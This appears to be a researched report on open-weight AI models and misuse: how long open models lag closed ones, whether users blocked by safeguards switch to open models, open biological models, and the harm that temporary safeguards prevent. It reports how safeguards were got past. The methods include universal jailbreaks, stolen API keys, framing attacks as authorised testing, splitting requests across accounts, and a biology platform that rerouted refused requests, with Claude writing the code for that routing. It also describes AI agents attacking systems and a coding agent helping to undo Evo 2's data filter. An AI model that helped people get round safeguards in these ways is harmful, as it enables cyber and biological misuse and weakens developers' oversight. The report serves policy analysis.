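China has more direct authority because most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese. Its national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published a new version of its AI safety framework on 14 September 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, TC260 wants developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about risks and specify prohibited uses. These recommendations cover how to publish a model but do not set a level of danger at which a developer must withhold it.

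Tse and colleagues report that the European Union's code of practice requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them, report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattacks, even when the models are open. These requirements make a careless release harder to justify in Europe, but they do not ban publishing weights.

### The case for publishing

Open weights allow work that a closed service can't fully support. Some research on how models reason and why their safety training fails requires direct access to the weights. Outsiders can check a developer's claims without asking permission. Hospitals and other organisations with confidential data can run a model on their own computers, and speakers of languages that large companies neglect can adapt one to their needs. Publication also keeps a few companies from controlling who may use AI and at what price. Tse and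 colleagues list all of these benefits and cite the *International AI Safety Report* for the view that such benefits may outweigh the added risk.

Of the arguments for releasing weights, defence is the most relevant to hacking. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which turned to GLM-5.2 to investigate because guardrails on leading American models had blocked its requests for help, Axios reports. An investigator has to examine malicious code and retrace the attack, which a filter can misclassify as an attack. Z.ai made the same argument for GLM-5.3, saying that an open world "must also have an open shield". It offered scans to maintainers of open-source software, many of whom could not access Anthropic's restricted models.

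Lambert, who defends open models, pointed out on 6 October that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its release. That counts against predictions of immediate disaster but is weak evidence of safety, because investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used, and attackers may need months to build a new tool into their operations. Later tests suggest they would have reason to adopt GLM-5.3. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model.

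Developers could provide many of the benefits of open weights without publishing everything immediately. Selected researchers could study the weights under contract, and vetted defenders could use a hosted version of the model with fewer refusals. Hosted access would have helped Hugging Face if it had already been vetted. It would help small software projects less, because developers have to decide whom to trust and usually start with large organisations. Private use and independence from the developer are even harder to preserve, because they require giving users a copy of the weights, which someone might leak.

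### One holdout is enough

The lag ends as soon as one developer, such as Moonshot or Z.ai, releases the weights of an equivalent model, even if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models closed. Suppose six developers can each build a model with some dangerous ability, and each is 90% likely to withhold the weights. If they decide independently, the chance that all six withhold them is only 53% (0.9^6). With ten developers, it is 35%.

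This is why many people think such abilities will inevitably spread. A Wired article reposted by traeai quotes Lambert calling GLM-5.3 another step towards the "inevitable proliferation" of very strong hacking ability.

Even if an open-weight model with these abilities was inevitable, withholding GLM-5.3 could have delayed it. The next open-weight model known to be as good at attacking networks was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out on 4 November. If Z.ai had never published GLM-5.3, that level of ability would have been delayed by 68 days, almost five times the length of the review. The delay might have been longer for exploit writing, because there is little evidence of how good Kimi K3.1 Pro is at that.

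A single developer's restraint matters most when that developer is well ahead of other open-weight developers, and hardly at all when several are about to publish similar models. In August, Z.ai was clearly ahead at writing exploits. Restraint would also matter more if fewer companies were competing to publish, which could happen if the chip rule slows Chinese laboratories and Alibaba keeps its flagship models closed. The remaining developers would then have more influence over the lag, but perhaps also more reason to publish, since they would get most of the attention.

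### Signs of real restraint

The best evidence that developers withhold weights because of danger would be a developer that finished a model it could profitably publish, found it too dangerous, and kept the weights private while rivals got the attention. No developer named here has clearly done this. Z.ai lost at most two weeks, and Meta and Alibaba may have gained from keeping their weights private.

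Z.ai announced before finishing the evaluation that it would release the weights in about two weeks, so the schedule seems to have mattered at least as much as the results. A review would be more convincing if the developer published its conditions for release in advance and continued the review until the model met them. The developer would then report what failed, what it changed and how the final version did on the same tests.

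Outsiders would need to check those results, because the developer has an interest in passing. They would need the weights before the public release, and enough time to strip the safeguards and test the model without them. CAISI or AISI could do this, although a Chinese company may hesitate to give an unreleased model to a foreign government. A Chinese laboratory or an independent company could do it instead, if the developer could not suppress the findings.

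Even then, one cautious developer would show only that restraint is possible. The lag would grow only if every developer able to publish an equivalent held back long enough to delay the first open release. If leading companies adopt the November framework and open-weight models still match closed ones at hacking after four to seven months, the framework will have changed how developers describe their releases without giving defenders more time.

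## Whether blocked users switch to open models

Some people switch to an open-weight model after a closed one blocks them, but nobody has measured how many. Modified open models have become the main tool for making AI-generated child abuse images. Hackers caught by developers of closed models mostly kept using closed models, often through stolen or fraudulent accounts. For biology, most of the public evidence comes from one company, and it does not show that anyone has switched.

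### The switching share

The switching share is the fraction of misuse blocked on closed models that moves to open-weight models. Suppose a developer blocks 100 people who want help with a cyberattack. If 30 come back with new or stolen accounts, 20 find a more lenient closed service, 15 give up, and 35 download an open-weight model, the switching share is 35%. A developer that wants to drop a safeguard because an open equivalent exists is assuming a share close to 100%.

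People who used an open model from the start haven't switched, because no closed model's safeguards affected them. The exception is people who avoid closed services because they fear monitoring. A safeguard has deterred them, so it makes sense to count them as having switched, but no developer will ever detect them.

Refusals by closed models give people a reason to switch to open ones such as GLM-5.2, which refused none of the hacking or biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it. Bans and monitoring give them further reasons. Attackers may also switch quickly. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos, quoted by The Next Web, says a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week.

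Whether blocked users can switch to open models depends on their skills and resources. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes attackers by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and how long they can wait. A criminal group with rented servers can run a very large open model soon after its release. A lone novice may have to find a hosting company, or wait for someone else to prepare a version with the refusals removed.

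A weaker model also deters some people, depending on the task. OpenAI argues in its cybersecurity action plan that attackers don't need the most advanced models to do real harm, and that capable mid-range models already help them.

Perhaps the main reason not to switch is that closed models often still work for people who misuse them. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of "universal jailbreaks", tricks that get past a model's safeguards on many different requests, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Criminals also trade stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a paid account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that a stolen key can be resold, lets the thief run attacks at the victim's expense and makes the activity look like the victim's. Someone who runs an open model instead has to pay for the hardware.

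Open models may be starting to compete with this trade. Roye Bass of the security company Halcyon told Axios that criminals can use GLM-5.2 to build their own tools instead of buying stolen keys, jailbreak prompts or purpose-built criminal models. Within about a week of the model's release, users of Russian-language hacking forums were discussing how easily they could get past its refusals. These posts show that criminals are interested in the model, but not that they have used it in successful attacks. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security, who described the posts to Axios, said that much of the AI-written malware researchers had found wasn't very good, and that most criminals still lacked the skill to use AI on a large scale.

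### Child abuse images

Bengio and colleagues reported in November 2025 that modified open-weight image models had become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Users' preference for open models is clearer here than in any other type of misuse.

Still, this finding shows which tools people use, and doesn't measure what share of blocked users switched. Many of these users may have gone straight to an open model without trying a closed one. The finding does show that a large part of one type of misuse can take place on open models when conditions favour them.

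Switching to open models is unusually easy for people who want to make harmful images. Kapoor and colleagues found that open image models are easy to adapt and that some run on a phone. The user needs only a model that can produce a convincing picture, not the best one available. The picture is itself the harm, so no difficult step follows, whereas a hacker still has to get into a network and someone making a biological weapon has to succeed in a laboratory. The share of blocked users who switch is therefore probably lower for those kinds of misuse, at least while open models remain weaker at the hardest parts.

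### Hackers who stayed with closed models

In June 2025 the security expert Bruce Schneier predicted that within a year attackers would be running models on their own computers, where AI companies could not observe them (Schneier 2025, *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*).

More than a year later, Anthropic was still finding serious attackers on its own service. Its September 2026 report covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including one it links to Russian state espionage. Several of the attackers worked hard to get or keep access to Claude.

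| Attacker | What they did | How they got access to AI |
|---|---|---|
| French-speaking hacktivist | Targeted 42 political, media and related organisations and got inside at least 14 | Stolen API keys, for a month |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft group | Stole customer data from software companies and demanded payment | Their own accounts and victims' keys, one of them for about three weeks |
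| Russian-speaking extortionist | Attacked about 30 AI companies in four days | Keys stolen from an AI company |
| Iranian malware developer | Built tools for spying on people in Iran | Free accounts spread across 16 organisations |

The extortionist tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, without success. That effort suggests the extortionist did not think open models were good enough. Claude refused nine out of ten of the Iranian developer's openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when the developer spread the work over smaller sessions. The developer therefore had less need to switch than the refusal rate alone suggests.

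A larger set of accounts suggests the same preference. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The owners of 560 of them had used AI to develop malware on a service that could identify and ban them, although they could have downloaded an open-weight model that did neither. The proportion of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. If many of the most dangerous users had been leaving for open models, that proportion might have fallen, although better detection could have hidden the change.

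These attackers had weaker open models to switch to than attackers have now. GLM-5.2, which was only a few months behind closed models at hacking, came out in June 2026, and Moonshot launched the stronger Kimi K3 in July. Someone who stayed with Claude in 2025 because open models were too weak might switch today. The share of blocked users who switch can therefore rise even if closed developers don't change their safeguards.

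OpenAI has seen attackers use several models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a group of Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT for help with phishing and malware and asked it about automating more of the work through DeepSeek. They asked before OpenAI banned them, so the ban can't have caused their interest. DeepSeek publishes its weights but also runs a hosted service, and the group may have meant the service. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) adds that OpenAI recognised one actor it had disrupted as one Anthropic had described, so that actor had used two closed services.

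### The attack on Taiwan's government

In August 2026 the Israeli security company Dream published a report on AI agents that had broken into the systems of an Asian government. *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) summarises Dream's account. The agents launched 12 waves of attacks over about four days, with up to eight working at once. They took over more than 85 government accounts and copied over 2,500 staff records. From there they reached other bodies linked to the government's systems, including a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies.

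Dream didn't name the government. *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (Blanchard and Satter, 2026) reports that the Financial Times identified the targets as Taiwanese, and that Dream declined to share its data with Reuters. A day after Dream's report, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed that hackers had used AI agents to attack government agencies in July. But the ministry described a mix of manual work and AI assistance, which suggests more human involvement than Dream's account does.

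Axios described the attackers' tools as open-source AI agents, but "open-source" here refers to the agent software, so the description doesn't show that open models replaced closed ones. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* names two such programs, Hermes Agent and OpenClaw, which give a model tools and keep it working towards a goal. The model itself can be open or closed. According to Lagonsin, Dream said only that the attackers used public AI models and got past the models' safeguards by presenting the attack as authorised security testing.

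The attackers' deception of the model is some evidence that it was closed, since they could have removed the refusals from their own copy of an open model. But many people run open models unmodified, so this isn't proof. Either way, Dream's findings don't show that a closed developer had blocked the attackers first.

The attack also didn't depend on the best available model. The agents exploited ordinary weaknesses, such as passwords that could be worked out from employee numbers, rather than previously unknown software flaws. An open model several months behind the frontier might have been enough.

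Tenable describes a second case with a clearer link to an open-weight model. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a lone Chinese-speaking operator who ran Hermes Agent with DeepSeek's reasoning model to search for vulnerable systems. The operator may have used DeepSeek's hosted service instead of a private copy. Unit 42 confirmed only thefts that the operator carried out manually. Tenable mentions no closed model that had refused to help.

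### What is known about biology

Anthropic's September report also describes biologists who ran into its safeguards. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them intended harm. Their work could lead to vaccines and treatments as well as to more dangerous pathogens.

In May 2026 one of Anthropic's filters blocked a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists, some with military links, in countries where Anthropic doesn't sell Claude. The platform's developers knew that refusals annoyed their customers, so they had built it to send requests to a competitor's model when Claude refused them.

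Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The developers then changed the platform to send biology requests to more permissive models from the start. Before release, they ran a test that failed if any request of the kind Claude normally rejects still reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code, which the developers had presented as a fix for excessive refusals.

This is the best-documented case of people getting around biological safeguards by switching models. Anthropic doesn't say whether the permissive models were open-weight, so the requests may have moved from one closed service to another. Still, switching can take little skill. The developers set up the alternative once, and the scientists could use it without learning to run a model or even noticing that their request had gone elsewhere. A developer could set up an open-weight model in the same way.

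Another researcher stayed with Claude but spent several weeks using weaker models to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters blocked such work on its stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4, which had launched without the ASL-3 safeguards, and moved to Claude Haiku 4.5 when Anthropic retired Sonnet 4. Anthropic judged that these models gave the researcher limited help, mostly with data analysis and planning. A closed developer can remove such alternatives by retiring its old models or adding safeguards to them, but it can't do this with published weights.

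In a third case, Anthropic's filters didn't intervene, so the user had no reason to look for another model. The user, a customer of an unauthorised reseller, had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The application focused on weakening a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

None of the public evidence cited here shows anyone trying to make a biological weapon switching to an open-weight model after a refusal. This may be because there were very few such people, or because they switched without anyone noticing. Anthropic believes it was the first company to publish evidence of possible biological misuse on its own service, so the public record is only a few months old. Permissive open models would have been available to anyone who wanted to switch, since DeepSeek-V3.1 answered nearly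 all the dangerous prompts in SecureBio's test.

### Hugging Face's switch to GLM-5.2

The clearest case of a blocked user switching to an open-weight model involves a defender, Hugging Face. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the company's investigation of the July break-in, which later turned out to be the work of OpenAI's agents. The attackers left a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face wanted AI models to reconstruct what had happened, which meant giving them large amounts of real attack code.

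Hugging Face first tried to analyze an attack log with leading closed models through their commercial services, but the safeguards blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Running the model privately also kept the stolen passwords and other sensitive data in the log from leaving the company.

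The switch drew more attention than the break-in, according to Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026). Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it, but said it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

Few organisations could switch as easily as Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models as its business and had the hardware and staff to run a very large one at short notice. But an honest defender has fewer alternatives than a criminal. Hugging Face couldn't buy a stolen account or trick a closed model into helping, and applying for vetted access would have taken time during an emergency. Well-equipped defenders could therefore be more likely than attackers to switch when blocked. If so, a strict filter would push some of the people it should help towards open models, while many attackers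 would find another way to use the closed ones.

A second case may have occurred that month. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes David Sacks, a White House adviser, as saying that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on. Sacks, who was arguing against limits on American models, made the claim on 19 July, after Moonshot had launched Kimi K3 but before it was due to publish the weights. Whoever fixed the bugs had therefore probably used Moonshot's hosted service, switching to a more permissive developer but not to a downloaded model.

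### Using open and closed models together

A misuser can use open and closed models together. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) found that a weak model without safeguards and a strong model with them could together answer many dangerous questions that neither would answer correctly alone. The weak model lacked the knowledge, and the strong one refused when asked directly.

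People already combine models. Anthropic found a Chinese defence researcher who was building software to plan attacks on air defences. The researcher used Claude and connected the software to a second model that ran on a private network. The chikungunya team kept using Claude to edit its research papers while the platform sent sensitive biology requests elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also notes that an operation may use different models at different stages.

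The switching share is harder to define when teams use both Claude and an open model. If a team moves a tenth of its requests to an open model, and those are the only requests Claude would have refused, it has moved all of its blocked work but still looks like an active Claude customer. In such cases, counting requests measures switching better than counting people.

Partial switching also means that an open-weight model doesn't need to match the closed frontier on the whole project, as long as it can handle the part that the closed model refuses. But the closed developer still sees some of the work and may be able to recognise its purpose. Brown and colleagues found promise in safeguards that consider a user's requests together instead of one at a time. People can weaken that protection by spreading requests over several accounts, as the Iranian developer did.

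### What the record leaves out

Closed developers can report misuse only on their own services, and nobody routinely sees what people do with a model on their own computer. Threat reports therefore mostly describe people who stayed with closed models. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* points out that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models to avoid being watched. Schneier's prediction could have come true for the best attackers without much changing what appears in Anthropic's reports.

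The reports also cover only some of the misuse that developers do see. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases for its September report, not typical ones. Guru and colleagues included only banned accounts for which they had enough detail. Neither set can show what a typical attacker does after a ban.

Victims can't easily supply the missing evidence, because an attack seldom reveals which model carried it out. When Hugging Face published its disclosure, it had examined thousands of the attackers' actions but still didn't know whether they had used a closed or an open model. Researchers learned about the Taiwan operation from a recovered archive of its files. Unit 42 found the lone operator because misconfigured software had exposed that person's workspace, but more careful attackers leave less evidence behind.

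In the earlier example of 100 blocked people, the developer might recognise the 30 who returned to its own service, but it would know nothing about the other 70. Based on its own records, the switching share could be anything from 0% to 70%. If closed developers pooled their records, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in effect when they matched one actor, they might also find the 20 who had moved to another closed service, which would lower the upper limit to 50%. They still couldn't tell the 35 who downloaded an open model from the 15 who gave up. Investigators would need evidence from the attackers' side to do that, such as seized computers or additional exposed workspaces, and it would come mostly from people careless enough to get caught.

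## Open biological models with no closed period

Models of DNA and proteins often have no closed predecessor. Researchers released some of the most capable ones with open weights from the start, so the lag is zero and there was never a safeguarded version that limited access to their abilities. So far these models have mostly been useful to specialists, because they are hard to run and their designs often fail in the laboratory. General-purpose AI agents are now making them easier to run.

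### What the models read and produce

A biological model is trained on DNA, RNA or protein data rather than mainly on ordinary text. Evo 2, developed by the nonprofit Arc Institute with Nvidia and several universities, works on DNA, which biologists write as a string of the letters A, C, G and T, one for each type of chemical unit (nucleotide). *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* explains that Evo 2 learns to predict the next letter much as a chatbot learns to predict the next word. Its training data contained 9 trillion letters, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026).

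A model that can predict the next letter in a DNA sequence can also write new DNA by continuing a sequence a user has started. It can score an existing sequence by how probable its letters are. Evolution tends to remove harmful changes, so a mutation that greatly lowers a gene's score is more likely to damage the gene. Researchers can use these scores to decide which of a patient's mutations to investigate further.

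ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, does similar work on proteins, which cells build from 20 kinds of amino acid. The user supplies part of a protein or some desired features, and the model proposes the rest. Other biological models predict a protein's shape or design small molecules for use as drugs.

None of these models can hold a conversation. Evo 2 takes in DNA letters and returns letters or numbers, so the user has to know which sequence to enter and what the result means. It is also hard to train such a model to refuse, because a string of DNA comes without a stated purpose, while a request to a chatbot often reveals what the user wants to do.

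Biological models are also much smaller than leading chatbots. According to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, most have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion, and GLM-5.3 has about 19 times as many. Hardware is therefore less of a barrier than for the largest open-weight language models.

### Open from the first release

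Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026) says the model was the largest fully open biological model when it came out in February 2025. "Fully open" means that Arc published the weights, code and training data. When the peer-reviewed paper appeared in *Nature* in March 2026, anyone had been able to download the model for a year.

| Model | Developer | What it works on | How outsiders first got access |
|---|---|---|---|
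| Evo 2 | Arc Institute and partners | DNA | Open weights, code and data |
| ESM3 | EvolutionaryScale | Proteins | Open weights for one version, a hosted service for larger ones |
| AlphaFold 3 | Google DeepMind | Shapes of proteins and other molecules | Closed |
| Boltz-1 | Researchers at MIT | The same as AlphaFold 3 | Open weights |
| AlphaProteo | Google DeepMind | Proteins that bind to a chosen target | Selected researchers only |

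AlphaFold 3 did have a short closed period. Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, reports that Boltz-1 followed six months later with comparable abilities, using a quarter of the training compute. Three graduate students built it in four months, according to Righetti, Lukosiute and Black (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*. Six months is close to the lag for language models. But many university groups could build a leading biological model, while only a few companies can afford to build a leading language model, so restraint by any single developer has less effect in biology.

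Epoch AI found published weights for about 23% of the biological models in its 2026 survey. But 58% came with the code needed to run them and 46% with their training data. These models are small and often cheap to retrain, so the field is more open than it appears from published weights alone.

Some companies also give outsiders no access to their latest models. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026), a follow-up from the spring, names Isomorphic Labs and Nabla as examples. Isomorphic credits part of its progress to private data. If private data becomes the main source of new abilities, open biological models could start to lag behind closed ones, although outsiders would struggle to measure the gap.

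### The survey behind the 3% figure

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. The figure comes from an Epoch AI survey. Villalobos and Atanasov (2025) describe the survey in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* and report that fewer than 3% of more than 360 models had safeguards. By either count, at most about eleven models had them.

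Villalobos and Atanasov counted data filtering, risk evaluations, refusals and access controls as safeguards. They recorded whether a model had any of these, but not how dangerous the model was or how well the safeguards worked. Many of the 97% without safeguards may not need them. For example, a model that predicts how well the body absorbs a drug gives little help to someone trying to make a weapon. The survey also found that the most capable models tended to have more safeguards.

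Epoch AI's larger survey in 2026 covered 1,196 models released since September 2024 and found safeguards on 3.2%. The survey included leading chatbots, 95% of which had safeguards. Among the other, specialised models, the share was 1.4%, which implies that only about 17 had any safeguard. About eleven had safety measures added after training, six were trained on filtered data, and one had requests or answers checked while it was running. Epoch AI used a language model to extract this information from research papers. Epoch AI checked by hand every safeguard the language model found, but not every paper in which the language model found none, so the survey may have missed a few.

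In a separate project, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, rated how dangerous 57 leading tools were for their Global Risk Index. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* says that they rated 13 "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning that each needs a closer look. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 61.5% of the highest-risk tools were fully open source, which works out at eight of the 13. Anyone can therefore download eight tools that specialists consider a high concern. The figure doesn't show that developers are especially willing to publish dangerous tools, because the index counts a tool's availability towards its rating, which makes open tools more likely to be rated Red.

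### Leaving out viruses

The developers of Evo 2 and of the open version of ESM3 relied on excluding some data from training. Evo 2's developers removed viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, other animals, plants and fungi, but kept viruses that infect bacteria. Such filtering is simpler than removing dangerous text from a chatbot's training data, because databases usually record what kind of virus a sequence comes from.

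At first the exclusion seemed to work. When the developers asked Evo 2 for sequences of human viruses, it produced only random DNA, according to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year*. *The time window before biological AI spreads* notes that the model also became worse at predicting the properties of human viruses. This hinders legitimate science, because vaccine designers need such predictions too.

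*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) tests how well the exclusion holds up once outsiders have the weights. The first part of its framework, BioRiskEval, measures how well a model predicts the genomes of viruses that infect people. The other two parts compare the model's predictions about mutations and about the severity of infections in animals with laboratory measurements. The paper applies the framework to a smaller version of Evo 2, before and after further training on the kind of data its developers had left out.

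The exclusion was less robust than the model's developers had hoped. Further training restored part of the missing ability, and even before that training the model contained some useful information. Recovery was easiest for viruses closely related to those in the new data and much harder for more distant groups. This suggests that excluding a broad group of viruses works better than excluding a few named ones.

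Filtering has withstood much more retraining in language models than it did here. One likely reason is that hazardous text is hard to collect, while many of the excluded genomes are public. But Wei and colleagues tested only the model's predictions and did not test whether it could design a working virus. Even after retraining, its predictions about mutations agreed only weakly with laboratory measurements. Models trained with those genomes included did only somewhat better, so the filter had removed only a modest ability.

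Righetti and colleagues found that an AI engineer with no background in biology could partly undo Evo 2's exclusion with help from a coding agent that never refused. They still judge the risk from Evo 2 to be low, because other public models already do better on the relevant tasks. The exclusion was therefore withholding an ability people could get elsewhere and, as with language models, one developer's filter protects little unless the others adopt it.

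### What the models have designed

In 2025 researchers used Evo models to design complete genomes for a bacteriophage (or phage), a virus that infects bacteria. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the first time generative AI had designed anything on the scale of a whole genome. The team produced 302 versions, and 16 worked.

About 5% of the designs worked, which is impressive for a new method, but reaching that rate took a lot of expert work. The team included the model's own developers. As Teran describes, they gave the model extra training, prompts and filters specific to the virus they were working on. They then had to make and test the designs in a laboratory.

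Phages were also a favourable case because they have small genomes, they can't infect people, and Evo's training data included millions of sequences from phages and similar sources. Someone trying to design a human virus would have a less capable model and face far more dangerous laboratory work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that some other models can generate designs for pathogens more harmful than natural ones, but it also says that AI-generated designs often don't function as intended.

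Most of the other published successes are smaller than a genome. *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* describes working new genes designed with an earlier model, Evo 1.5. Researchers have also used Evo 2 to write DNA that controls which parts of a genome the cell's machinery can access, and the designs behaved as planned in mouse and human cells, according to The Microbiologist.

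The 21 experts Teran consulted disagreed about how significant this is. Some called models like Evo revolutionary, and others found them underwhelming. Smaller tools built for one purpose still beat the large general models on many specific tasks, so size is a poor guide to what a model can do, which makes dangerous models harder to spot. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* argues that reporting rules based on training compute, which suit chatbots, may therefore miss the biological tools that matter.

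### Agents that run the tools

Lack of expertise has been the main barrier to misusing these tools. According to *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026), users often have to choose the right tool, work from a command line, prepare data, write their own scripts and interpret technical results. General-purpose AI agents can now help with each of these tasks. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents can increasingly do computer-based biology that used to require experienced biologists.

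*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading language models, some closed and some open-weight, as agents. When asked which tool performs a given function, many chose correctly about 80% of the time. They did worse when the question described a realistic design project and they had to work out what it needed. The agents could also run ESM3 and a second tool, but most did so inconsistently, often because they mishandled data. The researchers scored how well the agents carried out the steps but did not check whether any resulting protein would work.

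The closed models often refused or were stopped by a filter, particularly when a task involved viral proteins. A closed chatbot's safeguards can therefore limit misuse of an open tool. Someone who can't run ESM3 without help gains little from downloading it if the chatbot won't run it for them.

This protection does not stop a trained computational biologist, who can run the tool directly. It also lasts only until an open-weight agent can do the same job, and Reflection AI's tests suggest that some already can when the design task is simple. For novices, how long the safeguard lasts therefore depends on the lag between closed and open-weight general-purpose agents, even though the biological model itself has no lag.

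Closed developers also have to recognise when their agents are being used to modify a biological model, which looks much like any other programming job. This may be why the coding agent in the Evo 2 experiment never refused. Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers monitor the tools an agent uses and the code it runs, as well as the conversation. It doubts that safeguards built into the biological tools will be enough, because an agent may bypass or disable them. Stricter filters would interfere more with legitimate research, though, and scientists told Teran that chatbot safeguards already often get in the way of it.

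### The case for openness

Researchers can adapt open biological models instead of training new ones from scratch. Of the 1,196 models in Epoch AI's survey, 253 were adapted from an existing model, 58 of them from ESM-2, ESM3's openly available predecessor. A university laboratory that studies one family of enzymes can adapt such a model with a small dataset, whereas training its own might be beyond its budget.

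The medical benefits could be large. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, says that biological AI tools could speed up drug discovery and vaccine development by providing insights that once took years of experiments. Zakaria works on the index that rates such tools for misuse, so this view is not limited to developers. Open release can also improve the models. Stanford Engineering reports in *Generative AI tool marks a milestone in biology* that researchers around the world downloaded Evo 2 during the year of peer review and sent feedback that helped its development.

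Closing the models would not remove the danger entirely, and would create new problems. Teran notes that private tools may prevent some misuse but also make it harder for outsiders to know what the tools can do. If the best models depend on private data, advanced abilities could be limited to a few wealthy companies.

These arguments are strong for most biological models, which have little potential for misuse, but weaker for the few that could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. Fewer researchers need those abilities, and the possible harm is much greater. The Global Risk Index rated only 13 of 57 leading tools Red, so developers could restrict the most worrying ones and leave most of the field open.

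### Managed access to models and data

Managed access means letting people use a model or dataset only after checking who they are or what they plan to do. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, the nonprofit that published both of Teran's reports, has proposed a framework under which developers would assess a tool's risk, offer different levels of access based on that risk, and verify that users are legitimate. Developers could leave a low-risk tool open to everyone but require proof of a user's institution and project before granting access to a model that predicts how a virus might become more harmful.

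Some developers already restrict access to their biological models. Google DeepMind limits AlphaProteo to selected researchers, and a growing number of companies sell access to biological design models through websites without releasing the weights. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a language model for biology, to approved organisations such as Moderna and Amgen. GPT-Rosalind connects to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources. OpenAI controls who can use it, but many of the tools it can run remain open to anyone.

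Another proposal is to create the closed period that these models have lacked. *The time window before biological AI spreads* calls for rules on an "embargo window" in which evaluators would test a model before it spreads and consider how much more it could do with additional data. Such a test could have revealed the weakness in Evo 2's exclusion before Arc published the weights. An embargo of a few months would delay useful research, and Arc would still have had to decide what to do about a bad result.

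Controls on data may achieve more than controls on models. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million to train in 2021 and might cost as little as $50,000 now. The public database of protein structures it was trained on cost about $12 billion and took decades to build. If a dangerous ability depends on equally expensive experiments, a developer can't easily get it by writing better code. Righetti and colleagues support a proposal by Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) to require accreditation and approval for access to the most worrying new datasets on pathogens. RAND also recommends protecting both biological data and the tools themselves, in a roadmap described in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

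The data proposal covers only new datasets because people already have copies of the old ones. It also assumes that data is the main obstacle, which Righetti and colleagues consider likely but uncertain. A model might gain some dangerous abilities from public information, and agents could help by gathering results now scattered across many papers.

Both kinds of control would be hard to run in a field made up mostly of university groups in many countries. Three graduate students can publish a model in an afternoon, but they can't check thousands of applicants. A shared service could do the checking, although scientists at little-known institutions might find it harder to get approval than those at famous ones. Even one group that declined to take part could still publish an open equivalent.

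## How much harm a temporary safeguard prevents

In a simple model, safeguards that last six months prevent about a fifth of the harm a dangerous ability would otherwise cause over three years. The share is larger if defences improve in the meantime or if fewer blocked users switch to open-weight models. For a single catastrophe, delay lowers the risk only if something else makes the world safer in that time.

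### A simple model

The model is this reference's own illustration, and its round numbers are assumptions. It follows one dangerous ability from the month a closed model first offers it, using four quantities:

- *h*: the harm per month without safeguards
- *d*: the share of that harm that safeguards on closed models stop
- *L*: the lag in months
- *s*: the switching share

During the lag, safeguards prevent *d* × *h* of harm each month. Once an open-weight equivalent is out, a share *s* of the blocked misuse moves to it, so safeguards prevent only *d* × (1 − *s*) × *h* a month. Over *T* months:

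harm prevented = *d* × *h* × [*L* + (1 − *s*) × (*T* − *L*)]

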